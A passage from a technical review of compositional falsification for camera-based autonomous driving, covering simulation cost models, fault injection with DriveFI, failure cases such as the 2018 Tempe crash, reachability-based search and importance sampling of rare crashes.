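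The driving score measures more than collisions, so the 0.45 doesn't show that offline collision checks are poor predictors of closed-loop collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision result of the eight models, 99.5%, and came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. The collision results of all eight also lie between 97.8% and 99.5%, which makes them hard to rank.

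Closed-loop scores can disagree with each other, too. In the published results that the paper collects, VAD scores higher than UniAD (39.4 to 37.7) when slow driving reduces the score, but lower (42.4 to 45.8) under the benchmark's standard rules, which count slow driving separately. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models in a different simulated environment. VAD had the smallest offline error, but UniAD drove best, completing 47% of its routes successfully. AD-MLP had the largest offline error and drove worst. Offline scores may be enough to identify the worst models but not to rank the better ones.

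*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the disagreement partly to the use of recordings, in which neither the situation nor the other vehicles respond to what the model does. It adds that a good manoeuvre can get a poor offline score because the human driver chose a different one.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues also cite work by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found a regular relationship between offline error and closed-loop failures among models of the same design that differed only in size and training data. The relationship did not hold between different designs. A developer could therefore use offline scores to choose between versions of one model, but would need closed-loop tests to compare it with a model of a different design.

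## How much does the decomposition narrow the search?

Closed-loop tests take simulation time, and compositional falsification is meant to find a failure with fewer of them. It narrows the search in three ways, but only two of them come from separating perception from the rest of the system.

| What shrinks | Before | After | Needs the separation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1.8 million pixel values | three numbers for position, distance and brightness | no |
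| Situations | every starting speed and distance | the region of uncertainty (9% of the chart for the simple brake) | yes |
| Full simulations | one for every picture tested | one for every misread picture worth replaying | yes |

The reduction in pictures is by far the largest, but a tester can get it without the rest of the method by describing each scene with a few numbers and simulating the complete car in it, with no M+, M− or separate image search. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) did this in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*. They wrote seven traffic scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, and used the VerifAI toolkit to choose the values and run each scene in the CARLA simulator. The fair comparison for compositional falsification is therefore a search over the brake's four remaining numbers (speed, distance, lateral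 position and brightness) with a full simulation for each combination, because comparing it with a search over pixels makes it look far better than it is.

The other two reductions depend on the separation because they come from the two maps and from testing the classifier alone. In the AlexNet study, the network labelled 1,300 pictures, and the paper reports eight closed-loop runs.

Dreossi and colleagues argue that their approach is efficient and illustrate the saving, but they don't measure it. They don't report how many simulations a search of the same braking system would need without the decomposition.

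### A cost model

A rough estimate needs three shares. Let p be the share of starting situations that lie in the region of uncertainty, q the share of pictures that the network misreads, and r the share of misreadings in the region that cause harm. A full run from a random situation then fails with probability p × q × r, so a random search needs on average

1/(p × q × r)

full runs to find its first failure.

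Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.15, q = 0.05 and r = 0.5. Suppose also that a full run takes 60 seconds, a run with a stand-in for the classifier takes 0.5 seconds, and testing a picture on the network alone takes 0.05 seconds. These values are plausible. The cow detector misread 5% of its validation pictures, three of the six AlexNet replays crashed, and Viswanadha and colleagues report that one simulation can take a minute or more.

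The undivided search needs an average of 1/(0.15 × 0.05 × 0.5) = 267 full runs to find a failure, which take 16,000 seconds, or almost four and a half hours. To find one with 95% probability, it would need about 800 runs and 13 hours.

The divided search first maps the region with 800 half-second runs, for example from 400 starting points under each of M+ and M−, which takes 400 seconds. Inside the region it needs 1/(q × r) = 40 pictures, which take 2 seconds to test. The network misreads two of them. Replaying those two in full runs takes 120 seconds, and one of them causes a crash. The total is 522 seconds, about a thirtieth of the time the undivided search takes.

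The two ingredients can also be used separately, and the model shows what each contributes:

| Search | Cheap runs | Pictures tested alone | Full runs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 0 | 0 | 267 | 16,000 s |
| Maps only | 800 | 0 | 40 | 2,800 s |
| Image tests only | 0 | 267 | 13 | 813 s |
| Maps and image tests | 800 | 40 | 2 | 522 s |

Most of the saving comes from testing the network alone, because the network reads 95% of pictures correctly and each of those takes a twentieth of a second to discard. For a single failure, the maps add fairly little.

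The maps become more valuable as the search continues, because an engineer has to make them only once. Finding each further failure takes 122 seconds with the maps and 813 without them, so finding ten takes 1,620 seconds instead of 8,133. Developers can also reuse the maps after retraining the network, because neither M+ nor M− contains it.

The model assumes that the undivided search picks situations blindly, which favors the divided search. A sampler that learns from earlier results should need fewer than 267 runs. Viswanadha and colleagues found that two such samplers produced more counterexamples than an evenly spread Halton sequence did. Running five simulations in parallel also made their search 2.7 to 5 times faster without decomposition, although a divided search could run in parallel too.

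The model also treats a misreading as a single event, so r has to absorb the question of how many frames the error lasts.

### When the gain disappears

If almost every situation depends on perception, p is close to 1 and the maps exclude almost nothing. With p = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the undivided search takes 40 full runs, or 2,400 seconds. The full method takes 522 seconds, including 400 spent on maps that exclude nothing. Image tests without maps take 122 seconds. A car without a second sensor, like the one that brakes for cows, tends towards this case. If the network also misread nearly every picture, the image tests would filter out almost nothing, and running the complete car would be the quickest way to find a failure.

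The divided search also saves time only if the simulator used to build the maps is fast. In the example, it takes as long as the undivided search when a run with a stand-in takes about 20 seconds. If that run took 60 seconds, as long as a full run, the maps alone would take 48,000 seconds, three times as long as the whole undivided search.

With real simulators, the divided search can be slower than the undivided one. Using the emergency-braking times from Sorokin and colleagues, 30 seconds in CARLA and 16 in the simple simulator, the undivided search takes 8,000 seconds and the divided one almost 12,900. With their lane-change times, the divided search is faster, but only by a quarter. In both cases the simple simulator still ran the complete driving software, which takes much more computation than a small model of a brake. An engineer could map fewer points or skip the maps. With the emergency-braking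 times, image tests alone would need only about 413 seconds.

The speed of a stand-in depends on how much of the system an engineer can leave out. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, studied a drone whose software wrongly refuses to open the parachute outside a certain range of altitudes, even when the battery is almost empty. A full simulation of the failure took 24.7 seconds. They built a reduced model with two control modes and two variables, battery level and altitude, which ran in under half a second and showed the same failure. This supports the half second in the cost model, but it is one example, with a bug known in advance and no perception model. The half second also excludes the time people spent building the reduced model.

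The gain also shrinks if full simulations become faster. *FlowSim* (Wu, 2026) simulates driving networks without rendering images. A learned model predicts the network's internal representation of the next scene in 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step, so a 300-step run would take 12 to 18 seconds. In the example, the divided search's advantage falls from 31-fold to 9-fold at 15 seconds per run and disappears at 1.5 seconds. But FlowSim skips the part of the network that processes images, where the errors of interest arise, so it probably couldn't replace the final replay.

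When each simulation takes little compute, a simple search may be enough. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) analyses controllers that act on camera images, replacing the perception step with a learned model. The first stage of its procedure samples starting states uniformly and simulates each one. This stage takes the least compute and finds most of the failing runs.

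### DriveFI, the closest measured comparison

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports how much a low-compute selection step shortens the search on a complete driving system. Its tool, DriveFI, overwrites one output of one software module for a single frame, as a hardware or software fault might, and simulates the rest of the drive. It does not look for images that the perception system misreads. A hazard means that the car comes within a metre of an obstacle or leaves its lane.

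They defined 41 such faults, for example a brake command forced to zero or a detected obstacle that disappears. Each simulated drive has 2,400 frames, which gives 98,400 combinations of fault and frame. At nine minutes a run, simulating all of them for one drive would take 615 days.

DriveFI therefore predicts which faults are worth simulating:

1. It simulates the drive once without faults and records the variables in every frame.
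2. For each frame it computes a safety margin, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop.
3. A Bayesian network, a statistical model of which variables influence which others, predicts the car's speed, heading and steering angle one step after a given fault.
4. DriveFI recomputes the margin from this prediction and selects the fault if the margin was positive without it and is zero or negative with it.

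In one of the paper's examples, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle cuts in and reduces its margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault that raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment makes the margin negative, and the car crashes. The same fault probably wouldn't have caused a crash if the margin had still been 20 metres.

The researchers applied DriveFI to three urban drives with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. In less than four hours, it selected 561 critical faults. Simulating them took about 54 hours, and 460 (82%) caused a hazard. Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections caused no hazards.

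Jha and colleagues claim a 3,690-fold acceleration, which is 615 days divided by four hours. The four hours exclude the 54 hours of simulation and the runs that trained the Bayesian network. To get the training data, they injected each fault 20 to 50 times at random frames. If they did this for each of the 41 faults, it adds 820 to 2,050 runs, or 123 to 308 hours at nine minutes each. But the 615 days cover only one of the three drives. With all of this included, DriveFI was still between 120 and 245 times faster than simulating everything.

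The comparison with random injection is uneven. The 5,000 random injections appear to include 2,400 bit flips in a graphics processor, all in NVIDIA's driving system rather than Apollo, and most bit flips never reach the steering or the brakes. A fairer baseline would draw at random from the same list of candidates. If the 460 confirmed hazards were the only ones among the 295,200 candidates for the three drives, this search would find one about every 640 runs, or about eight in 5,000 runs. DriveFI's selected faults produced a hazard every 1.2 runs, so by this estimate the selection still reduced the number of full simulations per hazard by a factor of roughly 500.

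DriveFI selects faults by looking one step ahead from a recording of a fault-free drive, whereas M+ and M− need a simulation of the whole run. It is therefore suited to sudden faults, but not to a detector that misses a car for two seconds while the margin slowly runs out. M+ and M− sort starting situations, while DriveFI judges each fault separately, in any module. Of the selected faults, 24% changed the throttle, 18% an input of the control loop and 15% the type of a detected obstacle. Unlike the image search, DriveFI forces a wrong output without checking whether any image would make the perception model produce it.

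Both methods can misjudge which candidates matter. Of the faults DriveFI selected, 101 proved harmless, but nobody simulated the candidates it rejected, so the number of harmful faults it missed is unknown.

All 460 hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 frames, less than 1%. These critical frames are the closest thing in the results to a region of uncertainty. In one drive, they were the frames in which the software first registered a pedestrian and in which the car began to brake. Another drive had no critical frames because every other vehicle was in a different lane.

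### Comparisons since 2025

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have run both a divided and an undivided falsification search on the same system and counted the simulations each needs. MoDitector, by Wang and colleagues, has a higher yield of perception crashes, but it steers an undivided search towards one module, so its results don't provide this comparison. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) observe in *ScenicProver* that almost all simulation-based testing tools, including VerifAI, treat the system as a single block.

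ScenicProver comes close to the missing experiment, but it measures success by the strength of its guarantee about how likely a system is to meet its requirement, not by the time to a first failure. One of its test cases is an emergency brake whose perception system outputs the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues prove this and run all their simulations under the remaining conditions. With the same amount of computation, they obtain a stronger guarantee than by testing the whole system under all conditions.

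The excluded conditions are like the situations that are safe under both M+ and M−, since a camera error can't matter in either. But ScenicProver excludes them based on the manufacturers' promises, so the reduction in the search is only as reliable as those promises.

Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, divide the route into parts instead of the car. They test a neural driving policy on routes made up of straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts, and estimate how often it meets requirements such as not driving very slowly for more than three steps in a row. The undivided method simulates complete routes, while theirs simulates each type of road separately and combines the results, giving more weight to runs that start in states where runs on the previous piece of road tend to end.

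When each method had 15 minutes, the divided method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, and its estimates were closer to the reference values from larger samples (a mean deviation of 0.029, compared with 0.039). But it simulated the road types in parallel. When Pomalapally and colleagues gave it 15 minutes in total, 225 seconds for each of the four types, its mean deviation was 0.038, almost the same as the other method's 0.039. They conclude that the main benefit is reuse, because one set of runs per road type serves every route.

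A fair test of compositional falsification would have to match computing time in the same way. It would also have to count the mapping runs, which take up three quarters of the divided search's time in the cost model, and repeat the search with several versions of the perception model to measure how much time reusing the maps saves.

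## Which failures can the method miss?

Compositional falsification saves time by leaving some situations untested. Algorithm 1 discards every start that is safe under both M+ and M−, which assumes that a real perception model falls between those two extremes. Dreossi and colleagues call this analysis conservative. That is true for a brake where an earlier warning always helps, but it can be false for other machines, and the algorithm then discards some starts that end in a crash.

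### Errors that are worse than always being wrong

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 15 metres per second (34 mph). The conflict zone, where its path overlaps the cross traffic's, begins 30 metres ahead and is 10 metres long. Cross traffic will reach the zone in 4 seconds. The controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared as soon as the perception model reports cross traffic. The requirement is that the car is not in the zone when that traffic arrives.

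With M+, the car brakes at once and stops after 18.75 metres, well short of the zone. With M−, it never brakes. The car is 4.5 metres long, so it must travel 44.5 metres for its rear bumper to leave the zone. That takes about 3 seconds, and the cross traffic arrives a second later. This starting state is safe under both models, so the region of uncertainty excludes it.

If a perception model takes 1.2 seconds to report the cross traffic, the car travels 18 metres before it starts braking and another 18.75 metres while braking. It stops 6.75 metres inside the zone, 3.7 seconds after the start, and the cross traffic hits it.

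| Cross traffic reported after | Position of the car | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | stops 11.25 m before the zone | safe |
| 0.7 s | stops 0.75 m before the zone | safe |
| 0.8 s | stops 0.75 m inside the zone | hit |
| 1.2 s | stops 6.75 m inside the zone | hit |
| 1.7 s | rear still in the zone at 4 s | hit |
| 1.8 s | rear out of the zone before 4 s | safe |
| never | rear out of the zone at 3 s | safe |

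Delays between 0.75 and 1.73 seconds are dangerous. At ten frames a second, the car survives seven or eighteen missed frames, but not any number in between. Testing only the shortest and longest delays can therefore miss these failures.

The controller is arguably at fault. After 1.2 seconds the car can no longer stop before the zone, but a better controller would still drive it through in time. Algorithm 1 misses this because it reports controller faults only where the system fails with perfect perception, and this controller works with perfect perception.

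### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never labelled her a pedestrian, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

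| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the car's way |
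| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It treated an object labeled "other" as stationary and normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane. Only a woman's earlier positions would have shown that she was walking into the car's path from the side, and the software kept discarding them.

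By a rough estimate from NTSB's figures, the system could have misjudged her path for about 3.3 seconds and still stopped in time, but it misjudged her path for 4.4 seconds. The car was travelling at 19.8 metres per second and was about 107 metres away when it first detected her. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed about 41 metres to stop.

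When the system finally recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator, who was watching her phone instead of the road, and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor, so the labels were only one of several causes.

In compositional falsification, subtracting the two maps would probably have kept this situation, because a car that never detects the woman also hits her. But the next step, the image search, could have missed the failure because it looks for misread images one at a time. If the search only checked whether the perception model reports an obstacle, every frame would pass. "Bicycle" is also a reasonable label for a person pushing one. The harm came largely from changes in the label between frames, which no single image shows. A steady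 wrong label might not have saved her either, because in the short periods when a label persisted, the software still predicted that she would move along the next lane.

The result also depends on which parts of the software the tester counts as perception. The software wasn't built to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks. It might have predicted such a crossing from her movement, but only if it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout. If that prediction had failed even with correct labels, the crash would have shown up under M+ as a fault in the controller. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. But both detection and path prediction had changed in that software, so the simulation doesn't separate their effects.

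### When "wrong" has no single meaning

Swapping the labels works only if there are two of them. Uber's system had four, so each picture has three wrong labels. At ten pictures a second, M− would have to be one of 3<sup>56</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, sequences that mislabel every picture in the 5.6 seconds before the crash.

Position errors are harder still, because no single error is the worst case in all traffic. Reporting the car ahead as farther away than it is delays braking, while reporting it as closer may cause needless braking and a rear-end collision. Even small errors can be dangerous. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, simulated two self-driving cars that reach a junction without traffic lights at the same moment and speed. Each car has accurate data on its own state,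 but its estimates of the other car can be off by up to 1 metre in position and half a metre per second in speed. The controller gives priority to whichever car can cross first. Certain errors within these limits make each car's controller give its own car priority, so both accelerate into the junction. Dozens of simulations with random errors had produced no collision.

Swapping the labels can also miss a failure when there are only two labels, if the correct one changes during the run. Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second, and after 3 seconds a pedestrian steps onto the road 80 metres from the car's starting point and takes 5 seconds to cross. With M+, the car has 35 metres left when the pedestrian appears and stops in 18.75. With M−, the detector reports a pedestrian on the empty road, and the car stops before the real one appears. The detector then misses the real pedestrian and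 the car pulls away, but at 2 metres per second squared it covers only 25 metres before the pedestrian has crossed. Both runs are safe, the second because the false alarm had already stopped the car. With a detector that never reports anything, which is a far more ordinary failure, the car hits the pedestrian after 5.3 seconds.

An engineer can handle this case by using two pessimistic stand-ins for the perception component, one that never reports an obstacle and one that always does. The second also covers phantom obstacles, if needless braking can violate the requirement in that scenario.

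The method can miss failures that occur only when some learned components are right and others are wrong. Take the simple brake at 20 mph, where the radar alone is enough to prevent a crash, and add a second network that reports whether the next lane is free. If the camera sees an obstacle early and the next lane is free, the car changes lanes. Otherwise it brakes. Suppose there is an obstacle 45 metres ahead and another car in the next lane. If both networks are right, the car brakes. If both are wrong, the camera misses the obstacle, but the car still stops using radar. If only the lane network is wrong, the car changes lanes and hits the other car. M+ and M− test only the cases where all networks are right or all are wrong, which are two of the four combinations for two networks and two of the 1,024 for ten. Dreossi and colleagues list systems that fuse several sensors, and video instead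 of single pictures, as future work.

End-to-end driving models don't fit the procedure because they have no perception output to replace. An expert controller that knows the true positions could substitute for M+. An always-wrong driver is harder to define, because one that steers into everything would crash from almost any starting state, and the subtraction would then exclude almost nothing.

### Failures between the samples

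Even where M− is the worst case, extra runs near the edge of the region can't reveal a separate unsafe pocket. If the pocket covers a thousandth of the chart, there is a 67% chance that 400 random starting points (the number per map in the cost model above) all miss it. The chart then shows the pocket as safe under M−, so the search never goes there.

The image search can miss blind spots in the same way. Suppose a network misses any car within a range of lateral positions covering 2% of the road's width, in a range of light covering 5% of the brightness scale, at every distance from 30 to 60 metres. This blind spot covers 0.015% of the cube of pictures, and 1,000 random samples would have an 86% chance of missing it. If the search samples only distances from 30 to 60 metres, as Algorithm 1 prescribes, the chance drops to 37%. A blind spot this small can still be dangerous, because a stationary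 car in that position stays in it for the entire approach beyond radar range, whereas a blind spot of the same volume that spans only 2 metres of distance would last a tenth of a second.

The interpolation can then hide errors that sampling missed. With a limit of 0.1 and 300 test points, Algorithm 2 allows 30 disagreements, and all 30 could be cars that the network misses but the approximation predicts it will recognise. An engineer who picks candidates from the approximation alone would never replay those pictures. The engineer can easily fix this by keeping every misread sample as a candidate, whatever the interpolation predicts around it, and taking more samples. At a twentieth of a second per picture, 3,000 pictures from the right distances take two and a half minutes and would have a 95% chance of finding the blind spot described above.

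More samples don't help if the cause of the error isn't among the parameters. VerifAI found the missed traffic cones because its search varied the colour of the broken-down vehicle behind them. A search over only position, distance and brightness would have missed that failure. Each new parameter multiplies the work, by ten if the grid has ten values per axis, so people include only the parameters they expect to matter. Uber's test operators told the NTSB that they regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included such cases, but the software's design didn't account for them. A list of test parameters written by the same company might well have omitted them too.

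Dreossi and colleagues hope to derive the parameters automatically from training data, and to measure which ones the network's output is most sensitive to. Both ideas would make the method less dependent on an engineer's imagination, but the first can't produce parameters for kinds of scenes that are missing from the training data.

### Searching more than the region of uncertainty

The simplest way to handle the crossing example is to drop M− and search every start that is safe under M+, which keeps the crossing in the search. For the simple brake, this means searching 63% of the chart instead of 9%. Under the cost model, finding a first failure then takes about 710 seconds instead of 522, because the extra replays take more time than skipping the M− map saves. Each further failure takes about 510 seconds instead of 122. The extra time seems reasonable for a system whose worst case nobody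 understands, and both times are still far below the 16,000 seconds of the undivided search.

Putting the crossing back into the search isn't enough to find its crash, because a replay ends safely whether the detector misses one frame or every frame. The tester has to try errors of different lengths, and can already do so on the fast model by replacing M− with a stand-in that is wrong for part of the run. If the tester divides the first 4 seconds into half-second slots, there are 36 ways to place one unbroken stretch of misses, including the one that lasts all 4 seconds. The new region consists of the starts that are safe under M+ and unsafe under at least one of these patterns. It always contains the old region, and in the crossing example a miss of 1 or 1.5 seconds is enough to add the start.

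The mapping takes most of the time. Running 400 starts with 36 patterns takes 14,400 fast runs, or two hours, compared with 200 seconds for M− alone. The whole search then takes a little under half as long as the undivided one. If the misses can come and go freely, there are 255 patterns, and the mapping alone takes 14 hours, more than three times as long as the undivided search. An optimiser that looks for the worst pattern would need fewer runs than this grid. An engineer might also try a few delays first, because M− is good enough if longer delays always give lower robustness values, as they do for the simple brake.

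The image search also has to cover sequences instead of single pictures. This is easy for a stationary obstacle, because its lateral position and the light stay the same while the distance shrinks. Each approach is therefore a straight line through the cube, and the search looks for lines with enough consecutive misses.

### Working backwards from the crash

Yang and Ozay avoid choosing an error pattern in advance. Their search starts at the collision and works back towards the permitted starting states:

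1. Compute the lost states, from which disturbances such as gusts or slippery patches can force a collision whatever the controller does.
2. Find an ambiguous sensor reading, one for which every possible action would be a mistake in at least one true state that fits the reading.
3. Ask the real controller what it does when it receives this reading.
4. Collect the true states that fit the reading and from which that action can lead into the lost set. These become the new target.
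5. Repeat from step 2 until the target includes a permitted starting state, then run the scenario forwards.

The search queries the controller at few points, and the difficult computations involve only the physics, so a complicated controller doesn't make them harder. In the simplest example, something moves steadily towards an obstacle and has to pass it on the left or the right. Three hand-written controllers and a neural network all work in ordinary conditions. The search finds errors that put the estimated position right of centre when the true position is left of centre, and vice versa, so the controller keeps switching sides until it is too late to pass on either. A constant error to one side would have done no harm, because the controller would have kept to one side. Yang and Ozay found that failures caused by bad sensor data usually lie near such decision boundaries. The crossing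 also has two safe plans with a crash between them.

The method found each of these failures in less than 25 seconds. S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool that treats the whole system as a black box, ran for hours on the same four controllers and found a failure in one. Yang and Ozay point out that the comparison is unfair because S-TaLiRo has no access to the physics model. On 18 randomly generated problems, their method found a failure from a permitted start in 11. For nine of those 11 starts, ten random simulations per start produced no violation.

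The method requires known, simple physics, sensor errors with known limits, and a memoryless controller, which acts only on the latest reading. The last requirement excludes any system with a tracker, and therefore most real driving software, including Uber's. One version of the method handles up to four state variables, and a second, less exact version handles ten. If the search finds no failure, as in the other seven problems, one may still exist.

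For camera-based controllers, Yang and Ozay treat the camera and the network as one block and model an error as a picture taken from a slightly different place. They tested this on a network that steers a simulated car around a stopped truck. With a danger area 3 wide, sideways shifts of at most 0.17 were enough to cause a crash, and the search took about 40 seconds. The argument that real image noise could produce the same pictures assumes that a small camera movement changes the picture only a little, which Yang and Ozay concede is rarely true of real cameras. The approach also covers only errors that resemble a small mistake about position, so it can miss failures such as a network overlooking a car because of its colour.

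*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) also works backwards, but uses a simulator to supply the image for each state, so the errors are ones the network actually makes on simulated images. It computes the set of all states from which the controller ends up in a collision, and the images seen from those states are the failures. The method needs no perception output, so it suits end-to-end controllers, and it does not search the space of images.

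Reachability analysis does have to cover the space of states. Topan and colleagues used 7.2 million grid points for five variables, and drawing and reading one picture for each of that many points would take 100 hours at a twentieth of a second per picture. The pictures also show only one environment. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), describes the environment by a parameter, such as an airport runway in the morning, and a different time of day could mean computing the set of unsafe states again. That set also includes states from which no controller could have avoided the collision, so to find the failures due to the camera, an engineer still has to subtract the states that are unsafe with perfect information, as line 6 of Algorithm 1 does.

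## How likely are the failures found, and do they occur with real cameras?

A counterexample shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. The crash found with AlexNet, starting at 25 mph and 40 metres away, requires a stationary car in the middle of the road in dim light. How often this would happen in traffic depends on how often cars meet that situation and how often the network then misses the obstacle for long enough to cause a crash. Compositional falsification measures neither, because the image search is designed to find images the network misclassifies, and the region of uncertainty doesn't account for how common each starting situation is.

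A network's results on pasted or rendered pictures may also not hold for real cameras. The network may misread a picture because of a detail no real camera would record, such as a hard edge around a pasted car, or it may recognise every rendered car but miss a real one in low sun.

### Replacing the camera with error statistics

The closed loop can run without any pictures if a perception error model replaces the perception model. This is a statistical model that takes little compute and reproduces how often, and in which situations, the real perception model errs. The simulator gives it the true positions of all objects, and it returns the list that the real model might have produced, with some objects missing or misplaced. M+ and M− are the extreme cases, in which perception is always right or always wrong. The earlier stop-sign study used a simple version based on film of real signs.

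In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues made such models by hand to find out which properties of the errors matter. They connected Apollo to the LGSVL driving simulator and had the simulated car follow another vehicle to a red light. A Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, determined at each step whether the data sent to Apollo included the vehicle ahead. This let them vary the detection rate and the length of the misses separately. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the misses had a much larger effect, and when they were short enough the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

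But brief, frequent errors were sometimes harmful. In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road, and the error model sometimes made Apollo treat the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of this error approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake, much like Uber's car in Tempe.

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) later fitted the model to real errors. They ran Apollo's perception software on the recorded sensor data of nuScenes and compared its output with the dataset's labels. They divided the car's surroundings into cells 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, with four levels of visibility for each. For every cell they estimated the chance that a missed object stays missed, the chance that a detected object stays detected, and the errors in distance and direction. Where a cell had little data, they also used data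 from neighbouring cells.

They did this for a front camera alone, for LiDAR alone and for all sensors together, and ran each model 500 times in each of three scenarios. The car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. The camera model placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that Apollo did not predict the collision. It detected the pedestrian about as often as the other models did, so comparing detection rates would not have revealed the difference.

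It is unknown whether a real car with only that camera would do as badly. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that properly validating an error model fitted to real data would require physical tests, and their study includes none.

### Estimating the probability of a rare crash

An error model supplies probabilities, so it can also help estimate how likely a crash is. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) does this for an emergency brake in CARLA. The car drives at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind another car, which then brakes abruptly. The controller brakes hard whenever the detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. A run lasts 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the car must stay at least 2 metres from the one in front throughout.

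The detector was YOLOv3, trained on KITTI, a collection of real traffic photographs. Innes and Ramamoorthy recorded whether YOLO detected each of 37,498 labelled obstacles. They then trained a small neural network to stand in for YOLO by predicting the probability of detection from 14 numbers that describe an obstacle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. They do not say whether YOLO had been trained on the photographs that contain these obstacles. If it had, the network would underestimate how often YOLO misses obstacles in new photographs.

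At each simulation step, CARLA supplies the obstacle's true description, the stand-in returns a detection probability, and a random draw determines whether the controller receives a detection. Rendering and processing an image at every step would increase the simulation's computation about tenfold.

YOLO detects more than 90% of obstacles, so crashes are too rare to find by running the stand-in as it is. A second network, the sampler, learns where to add misses. It replaces the stand-in's probabilities with its own, based only on the distance to the car in front. Training takes ten rounds of 100 runs. After each round, the program ranks the runs by robustness value, keeps the most dangerous few, and adjusts the sampler to make such runs more common.

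**Correct for the added misses.** The sampler makes crashes far more frequent than they should be, so each crash has to count for less. This technique is called importance sampling, and the estimate after N final runs is

P(crash) ≈ (1/N) × Σ<sub>i</sub> ( I<sub>i</sub> × Π<sub>t</sub> f<sub>i,t</sub> / q<sub>i,t</sub> )

Here I<sub>i</sub> is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. For each step t of the run, f is the probability of what happened (a detection or a miss) under the stand-in, and q is its probability under the sampler. Π multiplies the ratios f/q over all steps of the run, and Σ adds up the results for all runs.

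For example, suppose a crash requires three misses in a row and the stand-in gives each miss a 1% probability. A crash then happens once in a million runs. If the sampler raises the miss rate to 50%, one run in eight crashes. Each of these crashes has a weight of (0.01/0.5)<sup>3</sup>, or 0.000008, and an eighth of that is again one in a million. A few dozen runs are therefore enough to estimate the original crash rate.

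Innes and Ramamoorthy compared their sampler with plain runs and with a cruder sampler that detects the obstacle half the time at every distance:

| Method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in's own probabilities | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection always 50% likely | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10<sup>−48</sup> |
| Detection always 50% likely | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10<sup>−44</sup> |
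| Learned sampler | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |

Ten thousand runs without a crash show only that the probability of a crash is likely below 3 in 10,000. At a probability of 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, a tester would need about 200 trillion plain runs to expect one crash. The learned sampler needed about 1,200 runs, including those used for training.

The cruder sampler produced more crashes, but its estimates of crash probability are far too low. It adds misses everywhere, including at distances where they make no difference, so its typical crash is about 10<sup>69</sup> times less probable under the stand-in than the learned sampler's. Its estimate is wrong by more than 30 orders of magnitude, yet the reported standard error for its 100 runs is less than a fifth of the estimate. A small spread between repetitions is therefore weak evidence that such an estimate is right.

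The same caution applies to the learned sampler, since its estimate leaves out any kind of crash it never produces. The standard error is 3.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, three quarters of the estimate. Training the sampler with two other definitions of the robustness value gave 6.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> and 2.0 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, which suggests that the order of magnitude is stable. Nobody can check the estimate against the true value, because that would take those trillions of runs.

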